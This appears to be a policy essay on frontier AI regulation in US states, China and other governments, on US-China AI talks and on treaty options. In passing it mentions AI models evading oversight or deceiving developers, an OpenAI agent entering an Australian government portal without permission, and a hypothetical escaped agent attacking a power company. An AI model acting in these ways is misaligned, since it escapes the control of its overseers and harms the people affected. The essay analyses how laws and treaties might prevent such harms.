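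Lawyers disagree about whether the three states' laws are uniform. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the states have effectively created a national standard, while Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an emerging patchwork. Companies do have to deal with three agencies and several deadlines, but the safety work the laws require hardly differs before 2028.

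Illinois legislators estimate that the three states have about 20% of the American population but 40% of the country's AI market. Many of the leading developers are based in California, so SB 53 alone would cover most of them. The other two laws matter mainly because they make it harder for developers to avoid regulation by moving. A developer that left California for Texas would still have to comply with New York's law if customers used its models in New York. It could avoid all three laws only by giving up the three states' markets, or by doing research elsewhere without releasing anything.

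New York's law may also be more likely than California's SB 53 to survive a court challenge. It covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, while SB 53 sets no territorial limit. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, this gives New York a better chance of defeating a claim that it is regulating commerce in other states, which the US Constitution restricts. If a judge strikes down one state's law, companies could still have the same duties under the others.

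### Washington tries to override the states

Unlike countries, American states have a government above them that can override their laws. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from a larger bill (eWeek, *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*). That November Trump demanded one federal standard "instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". In December he issued an executive order that aims for a "minimally burdensome" national policy, according to Jung (2026) in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*.

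The order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states that enforced laws the administration considered excessive. But a president can't repeal a state law by executive order. Hochul signed the RAISE Act later the same month, and Illinois enacted its law the following summer. At the signing, Governor JB Pritzker said that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation".

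In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws that impose "undue burdens". It argued that states should not regulate AI development at all, because development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The argument is reasonable, since a disaster caused by a model built in California wouldn't be confined to that state, but it supports passing a strong federal law at least as well as it supports blocking state laws.

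On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The 269-page bill would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that states could still regulate how people use AI. In exchange, large developers would have federal duties much like those in SB 53. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), these include preparing plans to manage risks before a new model's release and reporting critical safety incidents. The draft would also give $100 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that would write voluntary standards.

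DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft act could override all three state laws on frontier developers. If Congress had passed it early in 2027, the override would have lasted until 2030, two years after Illinois's audits are due to start. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because it would override so many state laws.

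Obernolte and his colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would set uniform national standards for transparency, incident reporting and independent audits, with duties that depend on a developer's size. The bill came two and a half weeks after Illinois became the first state to require audits. The June draft had already provided for independent verification organisations, so Illinois was not the only influence, but the state laws had become the starting point for federal ones.

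The FRONTIER Act will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027. Democrats won control of both chambers in the November elections. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) don't expect the Democratic win to end the differences among state laws, but they think it could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. The new majority could set a federal minimum and let states go further, which would protect Illinois's audits, or give up the state laws in exchange for stronger federal duties, though Trump could veto either bill.

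The states have prepared for a federal law of the first kind. All three statutes allow the state to accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is roughly as strict or stricter. Illinois will do so only if the federal rule also requires comparable audits.

### What companies do differently

Only California's law, SB 53, had taken effect by the end of 2026, so there is less than a year of evidence. Its most visible requirement, publishing a framework, changed company practice the least because the largest developers already had frameworks, although Anthropic published a separate one for SB 53 shortly before the law took effect.

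The law probably has more effect after a developer publishes its framework. The developer must now publish and justify any important change within 30 days, and it breaks the law if it ignores the framework or misleads people about following it. Employees who work on these risks can report violations to the attorney general, and the company may not punish them for it.

SB 53 also covers some research before any product reaches the market, which many AI laws do not. A large developer's framework must cover the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also send the state summaries of its assessments of those risks, normally every three months. These requirements are the most useful part of the law for a government worried about losing control of AI, although the state sees only a summary of the company's own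 assessments.

Nobody outside the government can yet tell how many incidents companies have reported. The reports are confidential, and California doesn't have to publish its first anonymised totals until 2027. New York's first totals are due in 2028 and Illinois's by the start of 2029. Even then, the numbers may be small because the definition of an incident is narrow. A developer that loses control of a model has to report it only if someone is hurt, the harm reaches the scale of a catastrophe, or the model deceived the developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, which apparently injured nobody, might not have qualified.

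There is little sign of enforcement. Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and Latham & Watkins's July comparison of the three laws for developers mentions no attempt to do so. Companies may have complied, or the state may not have looked closely. Although outsiders can see whether a company has posted its framework online, they can't easily check whether its engineers followed it.

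A start-up could also avoid the main duties by not selling anything. Even if it raised billions of dollars from investors and trained a model using well over 10^26 operations, it would not count as a large developer until its revenue passed the threshold. It would have to report incidents, but it would not need a framework or face the laws' main penalties. The threshold exempts small businesses from these duties, but it also exempts a laboratory that spends all its money trying to reach superintelligence first.

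### An easier problem than the international one

Similar rules can spread quickly, as they did in California, New York and Illinois. Governor Pritzker signed Illinois's law about nine months after Governor Newsom signed California's. By comparison, negotiators at the United Nations spent more than three years on a cloning treaty without reaching agreement. But states within one country have advantages that rival powers lack.

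American states have little incentive to go without an AI law, even if their legislators think the risk is low. Illinois has no reason to fear that California will use AI to defeat it. A state without a law could gain at most some jobs and tax revenue, much less than the prize in Grace's arms race game, and it would share the danger with its neighbours either way.

The states' courts can also order a company in another state to pay a penalty, and a company can't easily ignore a judgment in the country where it keeps its staff and money. Legislators in Illinois could check that New York's law was genuine by reading it, following lawsuits under it and talking to the same companies. All three governors were Democrats, which probably made copying even easier. Many other states have not passed similar laws.

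The laws also require little. A company can comply with all of them and still train the largest model it can afford, as long as it publishes its plans, follows them and reports accidents. Biologists accepted containment levels that similarly let them continue their research if they followed the rules. A state that tried to cap training would be requiring its companies to stop competing to build larger models, and developers who welcomed common paperwork requirements would probably lobby hard against a common limit on training.

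These laws mostly don't cover the federal government. Under all three, the risks from its lawful activities don't count as catastrophic risks, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. If China's leaders wanted reassurance that the United States was not secretly building a decisive military advantage, they would learn very little from companies' disclosures to the three states.

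## The United States, China and other governments

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's leading AI models, so parallel rules will restrain dangerous research only if both governments adopt them. The two countries can't rely on each other's courts, as American states can. At the end of 2026, neither government limits how capable a model its companies may train, though their leaders have agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other of serious accidents.

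### What each government requires

The table covers national policies outside the EU, as they apply to the most capable models.

| Government | Main policy | Binding on developers? | Does it reach training or internal use? | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Testing by agreement with companies | No | Some tests before release | Weapons, cyberattacks |
| China | Rules on generative AI services (2023) | Yes | Training data, for public services only | Content, public order |
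| China | AI Safety Governance Framework (2024, 2025) | No | Yes | Many risks, including loss of control |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act (2026) | Yes | Yes, if the company offers its AI to others | Accidents, harm to life and rights |
| Japan | AI promotion law (2025) | No penalties | Research as well as use | Growth, misuse |
| Britain | Testing by agreement with companies | No | Some tests before release | Misuse, loss of control |
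| Australia | Voluntary guidance | No | Mostly organisations that use AI | Harm to the public |

The US federal government used to require developers to report large training runs, but President Trump revoked the Biden order that imposed this rule. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests some models before release if the developer agrees, mainly for abilities that would help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. After meeting China's president, Xi Jinping, in September 2026, Trump said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is" and named the Justice Department as the main guardrail, according to *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026). Prosecutors can act only when someone has broken a law, and Congress has not passed a law against training a dangerous model. The duties specific to frontier developers come from state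 law.

China has more binding rules, most of which concern what the public sees. CADE's *Overview of AI policy in 15 jurisdictions*, a survey from a civil society project, reports that companies whose recommendation algorithms could sway public opinion have to register them and disclose technical details, and that providers have to label synthetic media that might mislead people. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI have also had to block illegal content and, if their service could influence opinion, file details of their algorithms with the government. The 2023 rules exempt anyone who develops generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a laboratory that trains a model and only uses it internally.

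Some Chinese rules do apply to training, but their purpose is to control content. Under requirements that a standards committee issued in 2024, providers had to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and at least 96% of those items had to be free of illegal or unhealthy material.

A 2023 measure on research ethics comes closer to addressing Grace's worry. It requires institutions that do ethically sensitive AI research to have an ethics committee, and it requires a second review by outside experts for some projects. These projects include models that could mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems for settings where safety or health is at stake.

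China's plainest official warning about losing control of AI is in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which carries no penalties. A standards committee under the country's internet regulator published the framework in September 2024. It describes a possible future in which AI acquires resources, copies itself and tries to take control from people. A second version, published a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. In 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, announced that it would draft a general AI law, which might have turned such principles into duties. CADE reports that China has since dropped the effort and regulates AI sector by sector.

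South Korea has gone further than the United States or China. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life of any model that meets the act's compute threshold and other conditions. They must also have a system for handling accidents, and report the results to the science ministry. But the act defines a developer as someone who develops AI and provides it, so it probably doesn't cover a model that a company builds only for its own use. It also exempts systems used solely for defence or national security. The largest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

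Japan's AI law covers research and development as well as use. It lets officials investigate harmful cases and advise companies, but it sets no penalties. Schwab and colleagues were told that Japanese companies tend to follow such advice anyway, but a foreign developer might not.

Britain's Labour government promised in 2024 to put requirements on companies that develop the most powerful models, but it has yet to pass a law to do so. Its AI Security Institute has some of the world's most experienced testers, but they depend on the companies' cooperation for access to models.

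Australia proposed much more than it adopted. A 2024 consultation paper set out mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, with a separate category for advanced and unpredictable models that could cause large-scale harm. Developers might have needed a licence or prior approval. In December 2025 the government shelved the guardrails and said it would rely mainly on existing laws. Then in June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal without permission. The accident changed the politics, and by November Information Age was reporting, in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, that stricter rules were on the way.

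### Losing control and losing the race

Grace expected every rational government to fear losing power to AI. Statements by American and Chinese officials are consistent with this expectation. In November 2023, the United States and China joined 26 other countries and the EU in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm from the most capable models and mentioned problems in controlling them. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that when the two leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Xi said their countries should guard against AI's safety risks together and ensure that AI always stays under human control. Nine days earlier, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent had spoken of keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation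 and competition* (2026).

Both governments have also said they want to lead in AI. The White House titled its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and China set a goal in 2017 of becoming a global leader in AI by 2030. In its plan, the White House did call for research on understanding and controlling AI systems, but one reason it gave was that the armed forces can't easily use systems they can't predict.

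A government can want both control and victory, but Grace's game depends on which it would choose if the other side held back. Trump has come closest to saying which he would choose. When he and Xi agreed on a system of alerts in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. That sounds more like a prisoner's dilemma than an assurance game, but it is weak evidence because he was talking to reporters, not answering a hypothetical question.

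The US and Chinese governments each suspected that the public warnings of September were a trick to make it fall behind. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued that stricter regulation would require cooperation with China. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that Trump dismissed fears of extinction as a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage. Chinese leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" meant to give America one. Amodei had made this suspicion easier for the Chinese to hold by also saying that the world should actively prevent China from becoming the dominant AI power.

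Both sides softened their language before the summit, but this kind of suspicion could make parallel rules fail even if the danger is real. If one government passes a law out of fear, a rival that thinks the fear is fake will not be reassured by it.

China's rules suggest another problem with the shared-interest argument. The Chinese government clearly wants to protect its power from AI. It has required companies to register algorithms that could mobilise the public and to check training data for political content. These rules guard against people who might use AI to challenge the Communist Party, a danger officials know well from earlier technologies. They do little about a system that might pursue power for itself. Grace may be right that all governments want to stay in power but wrong about the rules this will lead them to write.

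### Export controls on both sides

Washington also tries to slow China down by denying it advanced chips. Bessent said in November that the H200, from Nvidia's second tier of AI chips, was still the best that China could buy with a licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department moved to tighten the limits. The new restrictions include chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said cyberattackers were using.

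In October 2026 China's commerce ministry also proposed export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but would let foreigners keep using them through websites and apps. It also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

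These restrictions may be the most similar AI rules that the United States and China have, but they don't coordinate anything. Each government restricts what its rival can obtain and leaves its own companies free to build, so the similarity is a sign that the two countries are racing each other.

Chip controls could let the United States hold back without relying on Beijing's promises if they kept China from building a dangerous system, but they are far from complete. Bessent reported that China was ordering few H200s while it tried to develop its own chips, which he thought were "probably many years behind". Chinese models are much closer to American ones than Chinese chips are. If Chinese companies switch to training their models on domestic chips, American officials will lose one of their better ways of estimating how much computing power those companies have.

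Accusations of theft make coordination harder. A White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). If the charge is true, China can keep up partly by copying, so an American pause would also slow China until it had copied everything worth taking. The risk of theft also gives American developers a reason to keep safety research secret if it would help a thief build a stronger model.

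### Two readings of the policy texts

Researchers who compare governments' written AI policies disagree on how similar the policies are. Faveri and Bhasin found a good deal of agreement. They looked for national AI strategies in 205 countries, including some outside the United Nations, and sorted the contents of 74 strategies into goals, approaches and principles. They drew their categories from the strategies and coded passages by meaning, so two governments could count as agreeing even if they used different words.

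Most national AI strategies support research and ethical use, and share economic aims. They differ over human rights goals, public participation and principles such as diversity and inclusion. Regional strategies don't remove these differences. African countries follow the African Union's strategy fairly closely, while EU members share regulatory and economic aims but diverge on human-centred values. Faveri and Bhasin call this "divergence within convergence", because governments adopt the same general language and then choose different means. They also think governments are running out of time to develop AI policy independently. Only 49 countries had a strategy by the end of 2020, and governments that wrote one later had more examples to copy.

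Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official texts from the United States, the EU and China from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, Biden's order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. A program moved through each text 15 words at a time and recorded which terms appeared together. The researchers then measured how strongly two terms, x and y, attract each other:

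NPMI = ln[p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y))] / −ln p(x,y)

Here p(x) is the share of 15-word windows that contain x, and p(x,y) is the share that contain both x and y. The score is 0 if the terms appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 if they always appear together. For example, if each term is in 10% of the windows and both are in 5%, the score is 0.54.

Guo and Zhang also mapped the terms as a network. A term's degree is the share of other terms it connects to. Its eigenvector centrality is high if the terms it connects to are well connected, and Guo and Zhang treat this measure as a sign of where governing actually happens.

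| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term with the most connections | High risk (0.367) | Risk (0.388) | Safety/security (0.286) |
| Terms with the most influence | Conformity assessment, notified body | Education, employment, finance | Generated content, labelling |
| Words closest to "safety" | Health (0.517), security (0.319) | Robustness (0.383), reliability (0.342) | Stability (0.242), testing (0.226) |

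Guo and Zhang conclude that the European, American and Chinese governments use the same words for different things. On this reading, European officials treat AI as a product to certify, American officials treat it as a system whose performance they can improve in each industry, and Chinese officials treat it as part of the infrastructure of society.

The finding is plausible and agrees with the content of China's rules, but the numbers are less reliable than they look. All the degree scores are multiples of 1/49, which suggests that each network had only 50 terms. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so some of the difference comes from the language. The texts also differ in kind, and a long statute like the AI Act contains more about procedure than a diplomatic initiative does. Trump revoked Biden's order in the middle of the period, so some of the American results describe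 a policy that no longer exists.

Both studies can be right because they measure different stages of policy. Faveri and Bhasin record whether a government has adopted an aim, while Guo and Zhang examine what accompanies that aim once officials start turning it into rules. A Chinese regulator and a European one can both sincerely support safe AI, but the first may ask for a content filter and the second for technical documentation. Holzinger and colleagues found a similar gap in environmental policy between agreeing to limit a pollutant and agreeing on how strict the limit should be.

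Guo and Zhang go further and suggest that coordination fails because governments have no shared object to regulate, not because their values differ. This seems too strong. Governments could restrain the same laboratory work through very different procedures, as Soviet inspectors and American funding agencies both did with recombinant DNA. The differences matter less than whether any of the procedures catches the dangerous case. A model that could carry out AI research almost unsupervised, but never produced anything politically awkward, might easily pass China's content tests, and no federal rule in the United States would stop it. A small chatbot that mocked the Communist Party would be much more likely to fail those tests, though it would endanger nobody.

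The mismatch also makes trust harder to build. An American official who reads that a Chinese model has passed its safety assessment learns mainly that it avoids forbidden subjects. The official would still have to ask whether anyone tested the model's ability to escape control.

### A dialogue and an alert channel

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). American and Chinese officials had held such talks only once before, in Geneva in 2024. DigiChina's *Forum*, in which specialists assessed the Beijing visit, treated it as uncertain whether the new channels would be useful.

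China's commerce ministry said the first session took place in September during a round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). This was practical because the trade negotiators already met regularly. It also makes the discussion of AI depend on the state of the trade relationship, and it meant that the discussion began among tariff specialists.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that the visit ended without a formal AI agreement. However, the two governments published matching commitments. They established a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed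 to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

The American text calls the subject "super intelligence", or SI, which is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not just for machines far beyond human ability. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced an agreement on artificial intelligence. Officials can presumably work with the different names, but it would be more serious if they disagreed about what counts as an incident, which neither text defines.

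China also doesn't want the arrangement to replace wider talks. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported that a foreign ministry spokesperson, asked whether the arrangement would be enough to govern AI globally, said the UN should be the main channel and exchanges with the United States were an important pathway.

The next round of talks was due in November, or by November according to the White House account reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Bessent set out an agenda on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them. Each side would also be able to alert the other directly to serious incidents. A week later, public statements still didn't explain who would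 staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026).

The main event was an hour-long meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described the two leaders holding hands and briefly hugging, with disputes over chips and export controls still unsettled. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed on basic guardrails and discussed superintelligence without settling what it meant. The official Chinese account does not mention these guardrails. No separate session of the dialogue appears to have produced a public result, so the only known results from November are statements by the leaders and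 their officials. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Human control of military decisions

Bessent made the most specific of these statements the day after the meeting, when he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He counted the agreement among the main achievements of Trump's trip and said competition between the two countries would not affect it.

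In November 2024 Biden and Xi set a precedent by affirming that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new pledge would cover far more decisions, since armies make many more about drones, targets and cyberattacks than about nuclear war.

How much more depends on which of Bessent's statements applies. He first spoke of human involvement in "any military decisions" and then said that no "major military operation" should begin without a person. The first version would rule out an armed drone choosing its own target, while the second would allow it if a person had ordered the operation. The word "involved" is also vague, because it covers an officer who approves a machine's recommendations every few seconds.

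In Xinhua's account of the meeting, Xi calls for human control of AI in general, with no mention of a military pledge. China may well have agreed to one in private, and Xi's general principle would include it, but only the American account of the pledge is public. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

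Even a precise and sincere pledge would not address most of Grace's concern, because it governs how armed forces use AI and she worries about the research that produces it. A government could keep an officer in charge of every weapon and still build a system that nobody can control. The pledge does address one path to catastrophe that both governments can easily imagine, in which a machine starts a war by mistake. Neither would have to give up a sure military advantage, since commanders have their own reasons to want weapons that act only on orders.

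### Between parallel rules and a treaty

The dialogue and the alert channel are somewhere between parallel rules and a treaty. The United States and China made explicit promises to each other, which Grace's argument doesn't require. But those promises only cover sharing information and don't affect either country's rules on AI research. Either government can withdraw without breaking a treaty.

ChinaTechNews.com compared the channel to a nuclear hotline. Washington and Moscow set up theirs in 1963 so that an accident or a misread signal wouldn't start a war. That hotline didn't limit weapons either, but both sides wanted it regardless of who was ahead in the arms race. An AI channel could help in the same way if, for example, an American AI agent escaped and attacked a Chinese power company. Without a quick explanation, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate.

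The channel might also help build the trust that Grace's game requires. Suppose Washington thinks it 50% likely that Beijing takes the danger seriously, and that a government would report a grave accident 80% of the time if it took the danger seriously and 20% of the time if it didn't. A single Chinese report would then raise Washington's estimate to 80%. These numbers are invented, and a government could take the danger seriously without holding back, but a frank report of an embarrassing accident would be better evidence of Beijing's concern than another speech about human control.

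Washington would learn much less from a year without an alert than from an alert. If the chance of a grave accident in a given year were 10%, such a year would lower Washington's estimate only from 50% to about 48%, because the most likely explanation is that no accident happened. An alert can also make a rival speed up, as *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* showed.

The dialogue could be more useful than the channel from day to day, since officials can compare how they test models without waiting for an accident. They might discover that both sides already test for the same dangerous abilities, or that one side doesn't test for them at all. Former American officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) said that such talks give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That is a good reason for Americans to attend,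 but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say little, and American officials presumably have the same reason to be cautious.

Beijing can currently learn more from public sources than Washington can. Large American developers publish their safety frameworks, Congress debates its bills in the open, and even the break-in at Hugging Face became public. American officials can read China's regulations and technical standards, and the draft export list suggests which technologies Beijing considers most valuable. But China's rules on generative AI require companies only to file information with the government, not to publish how they would handle a model that escaped their control.

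Neither government has offered to let the other see its secret programmes. The September commitments provide for conversations and alerts, which a government could easily continue even if it had decided to race.

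## What a treaty could add to parallel rules

A treaty could oblige the United States and China to admit each other's inspectors to their laboratories, which neither parallel rules nor the two countries' new incident channel does. Calls for international rules grew in September 2026, after the heads of leading AI companies warned about the technology's dangers. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) argued that the warnings made work on international law urgent. World leaders at the United Nations called for pacing and coordination that month. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed this on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, but wanted practical solutions. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI had joined Anthropic in calling for an international AI watchdog.

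### Why one country might be enough

In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) reviewed proposals for preventing an AI disaster and argued that one uncooperative nation might be enough to cause one. Even if the first AGI were expensive to develop, copying it would be cheap, so it could spread quickly from wherever somebody built it.

How much this matters depends on how many countries could build one. If each of those countries decided independently and had a 99% chance of holding back, the chance that all of them did would be about 98% for two countries and about 14% for all of the world's 195 or so.

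The researcher Matthew Barnett argued in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) that a permanent ban gets harder to enforce as chips and training methods improve, because smaller groups can afford to build a dangerous system. If the cost fell by two-thirds every year, a system that costs $1 billion to train now would cost about $4 million in five years. Barnett thought an indefinite pause would need something close to a world government, and saw this as a reason not to attempt one. In 2023 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever of OpenAI similarly wrote that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work.

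The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more general argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. One ball might be black, meaning a technology that will very probably devastate civilisation unless governments gain much more control than they have now. If the technology lets small groups cause mass destruction, every state has to police its own people closely. If it gives powerful states a reason to strike first, restraining them takes effective global governance. Similar national laws could in principle provide the policing, but they are poorly suited to restraining the governments that write them. Advanced AI could create both problems. Bostrom offered this as a hypothesis and recognised that a tyrant could also use such strong powers.

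These arguments support something stronger than a treaty. If a single holdout is enough for catastrophe, a treaty has the same weakness as parallel rules, because countries can refuse to sign it. Sotala and Yampolskiy still count regulation among the most promising medium-term responses, and they expect limits in one country to influence others. That influence helps in Grace's assurance game, because each state's restraint gives its rival a reason to hold back.

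The lawyer Grant Wilson proposed a less drastic form of central organisation in 2013. His treaty would oblige states to regulate dangerous research on AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology, and would include a body of experts, laboratory safeguards and oversight of scientific publications. National authorities would still do most of the regulating, so the result would be parallel national rules, but governments would have an obligation to one another to adopt them.

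### A draft treaty

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The American institute has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. The table lists the proposal's main provisions and shows whether a country could adopt each one without a treaty.

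| Subject | What members would do | Possible without a treaty? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Ban runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22 | Yes |
| Chips | Keep any cluster stronger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a monitored facility | Yes |
| Research | Ban work that advances towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect | Yes |
| Verification | Track chips and check how other members use them | Only at home |
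| Outsiders | Keep chips from countries that refuse to join, and act against dangerous projects there | Partly |

Countries could therefore pass most of the draft as national law now. The obstacle is that few governments want a law whose limit is far below what leading companies already use. The researchers admit that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. They also expect new ways of developing AI to make the agreement less effective.

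### Inspection

A government can inspect laboratories at home, but its rivals have little reason to trust the results. They can learn something on their own by photographing data centres from satellites, tracking chip sales and spying. Governments can also invite each other to visit their facilities. In 1987 Argentina's president showed his Brazilian counterpart a uranium enrichment plant that Argentina had built in secret, and Brazil reciprocated the next year. The two countries did not sign an agreement on joint inspections until 1991.

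A treaty without inspectors may add very little. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which has no inspection system, and secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for years afterwards.

Inspectors don't have to be perfect to be useful. Suppose a state in Grace's game needs 80% confidence that its rival is holding back, but has only 60%. Inspectors would catch a cheating rival with probability d and never accuse an honest one. If they find nothing, the state's confidence rises to

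0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4(1 − d)),

which reaches 80% when d is 62.5%. Inspectors who miss three cheats in eight would therefore be good enough. At p = 0.5, anyway. A state that saw less danger would need better ones.

Parallel rules are weakest on inspection, because a government that invites inspectors can stop inviting them just when it has something to hide. A treaty can give inspectors a right to return. However, an inspector who sees enough to be sure what a laboratory is doing may also see enough to copy it, so governments with the most advanced models have a reason to refuse inspections.

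### Keeping a promise

Governments can leave treaties too. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. President George W. Bush took the United States out of a treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, after giving the required six months' notice. He did not need Congress's approval, but he would have needed it to repeal a statute. An American law against training dangerous models could therefore bind a president more firmly than a treaty, although a president could neglect to enforce it.

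A treaty would have two main advantages. Other countries could object to a breach as a wrong done to them, and a notice period for withdrawal, if long enough, would give them time to respond. In one case in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower needed only 4.4 months to catch up after a long pause, so three months' notice would use up most of the time available. Notice would also be useless against a country that had already started cheating.

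Countries could get part of this effect by writing conditions into their own laws. An American limit could lapse if China lifted its limit, and vice versa. This would suit an assurance game, because each side would announce in advance that it will match the other. But if one side wrongly concluded that the other had lifted its limit, the condition could start a race.

### Payment and pressure

Some countries will want a reward for limiting AI research. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a fund that helps poorer countries pay to replace them. It also restricts trade in those chemicals with countries outside the treaty.

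Governments can offer money or refuse trade without a treaty, but each would rather another government paid. Suppose a country could earn $20 billion by hosting a forbidden laboratory, and ten other countries would each pay up to $5 billion to prevent it. Together they would pay up to $50 billion, but none would pay $20 billion alone. A treaty can set each country's share, but it can also encourage more countries to threaten to host a laboratory in order to be paid not to.

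Governments acting separately can apply pressure more easily than they can provide payment. A handful of companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan are vital to making the most advanced AI chips, so a few governments could keep those chips from a small haven. This would have little effect on the United States, which designs most of the chips, and China is building its own.

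### A common measure

Companies or countries that want to stop at the same point have to be able to recognise it. In late 2026, two leading AI companies publicly disagreed about how to recognise it.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed measuring AI models by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If the N tokens that actually come next had probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

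log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

A lower score means better predictions. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69. The score is also called pretraining loss, because developers measure it after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text.

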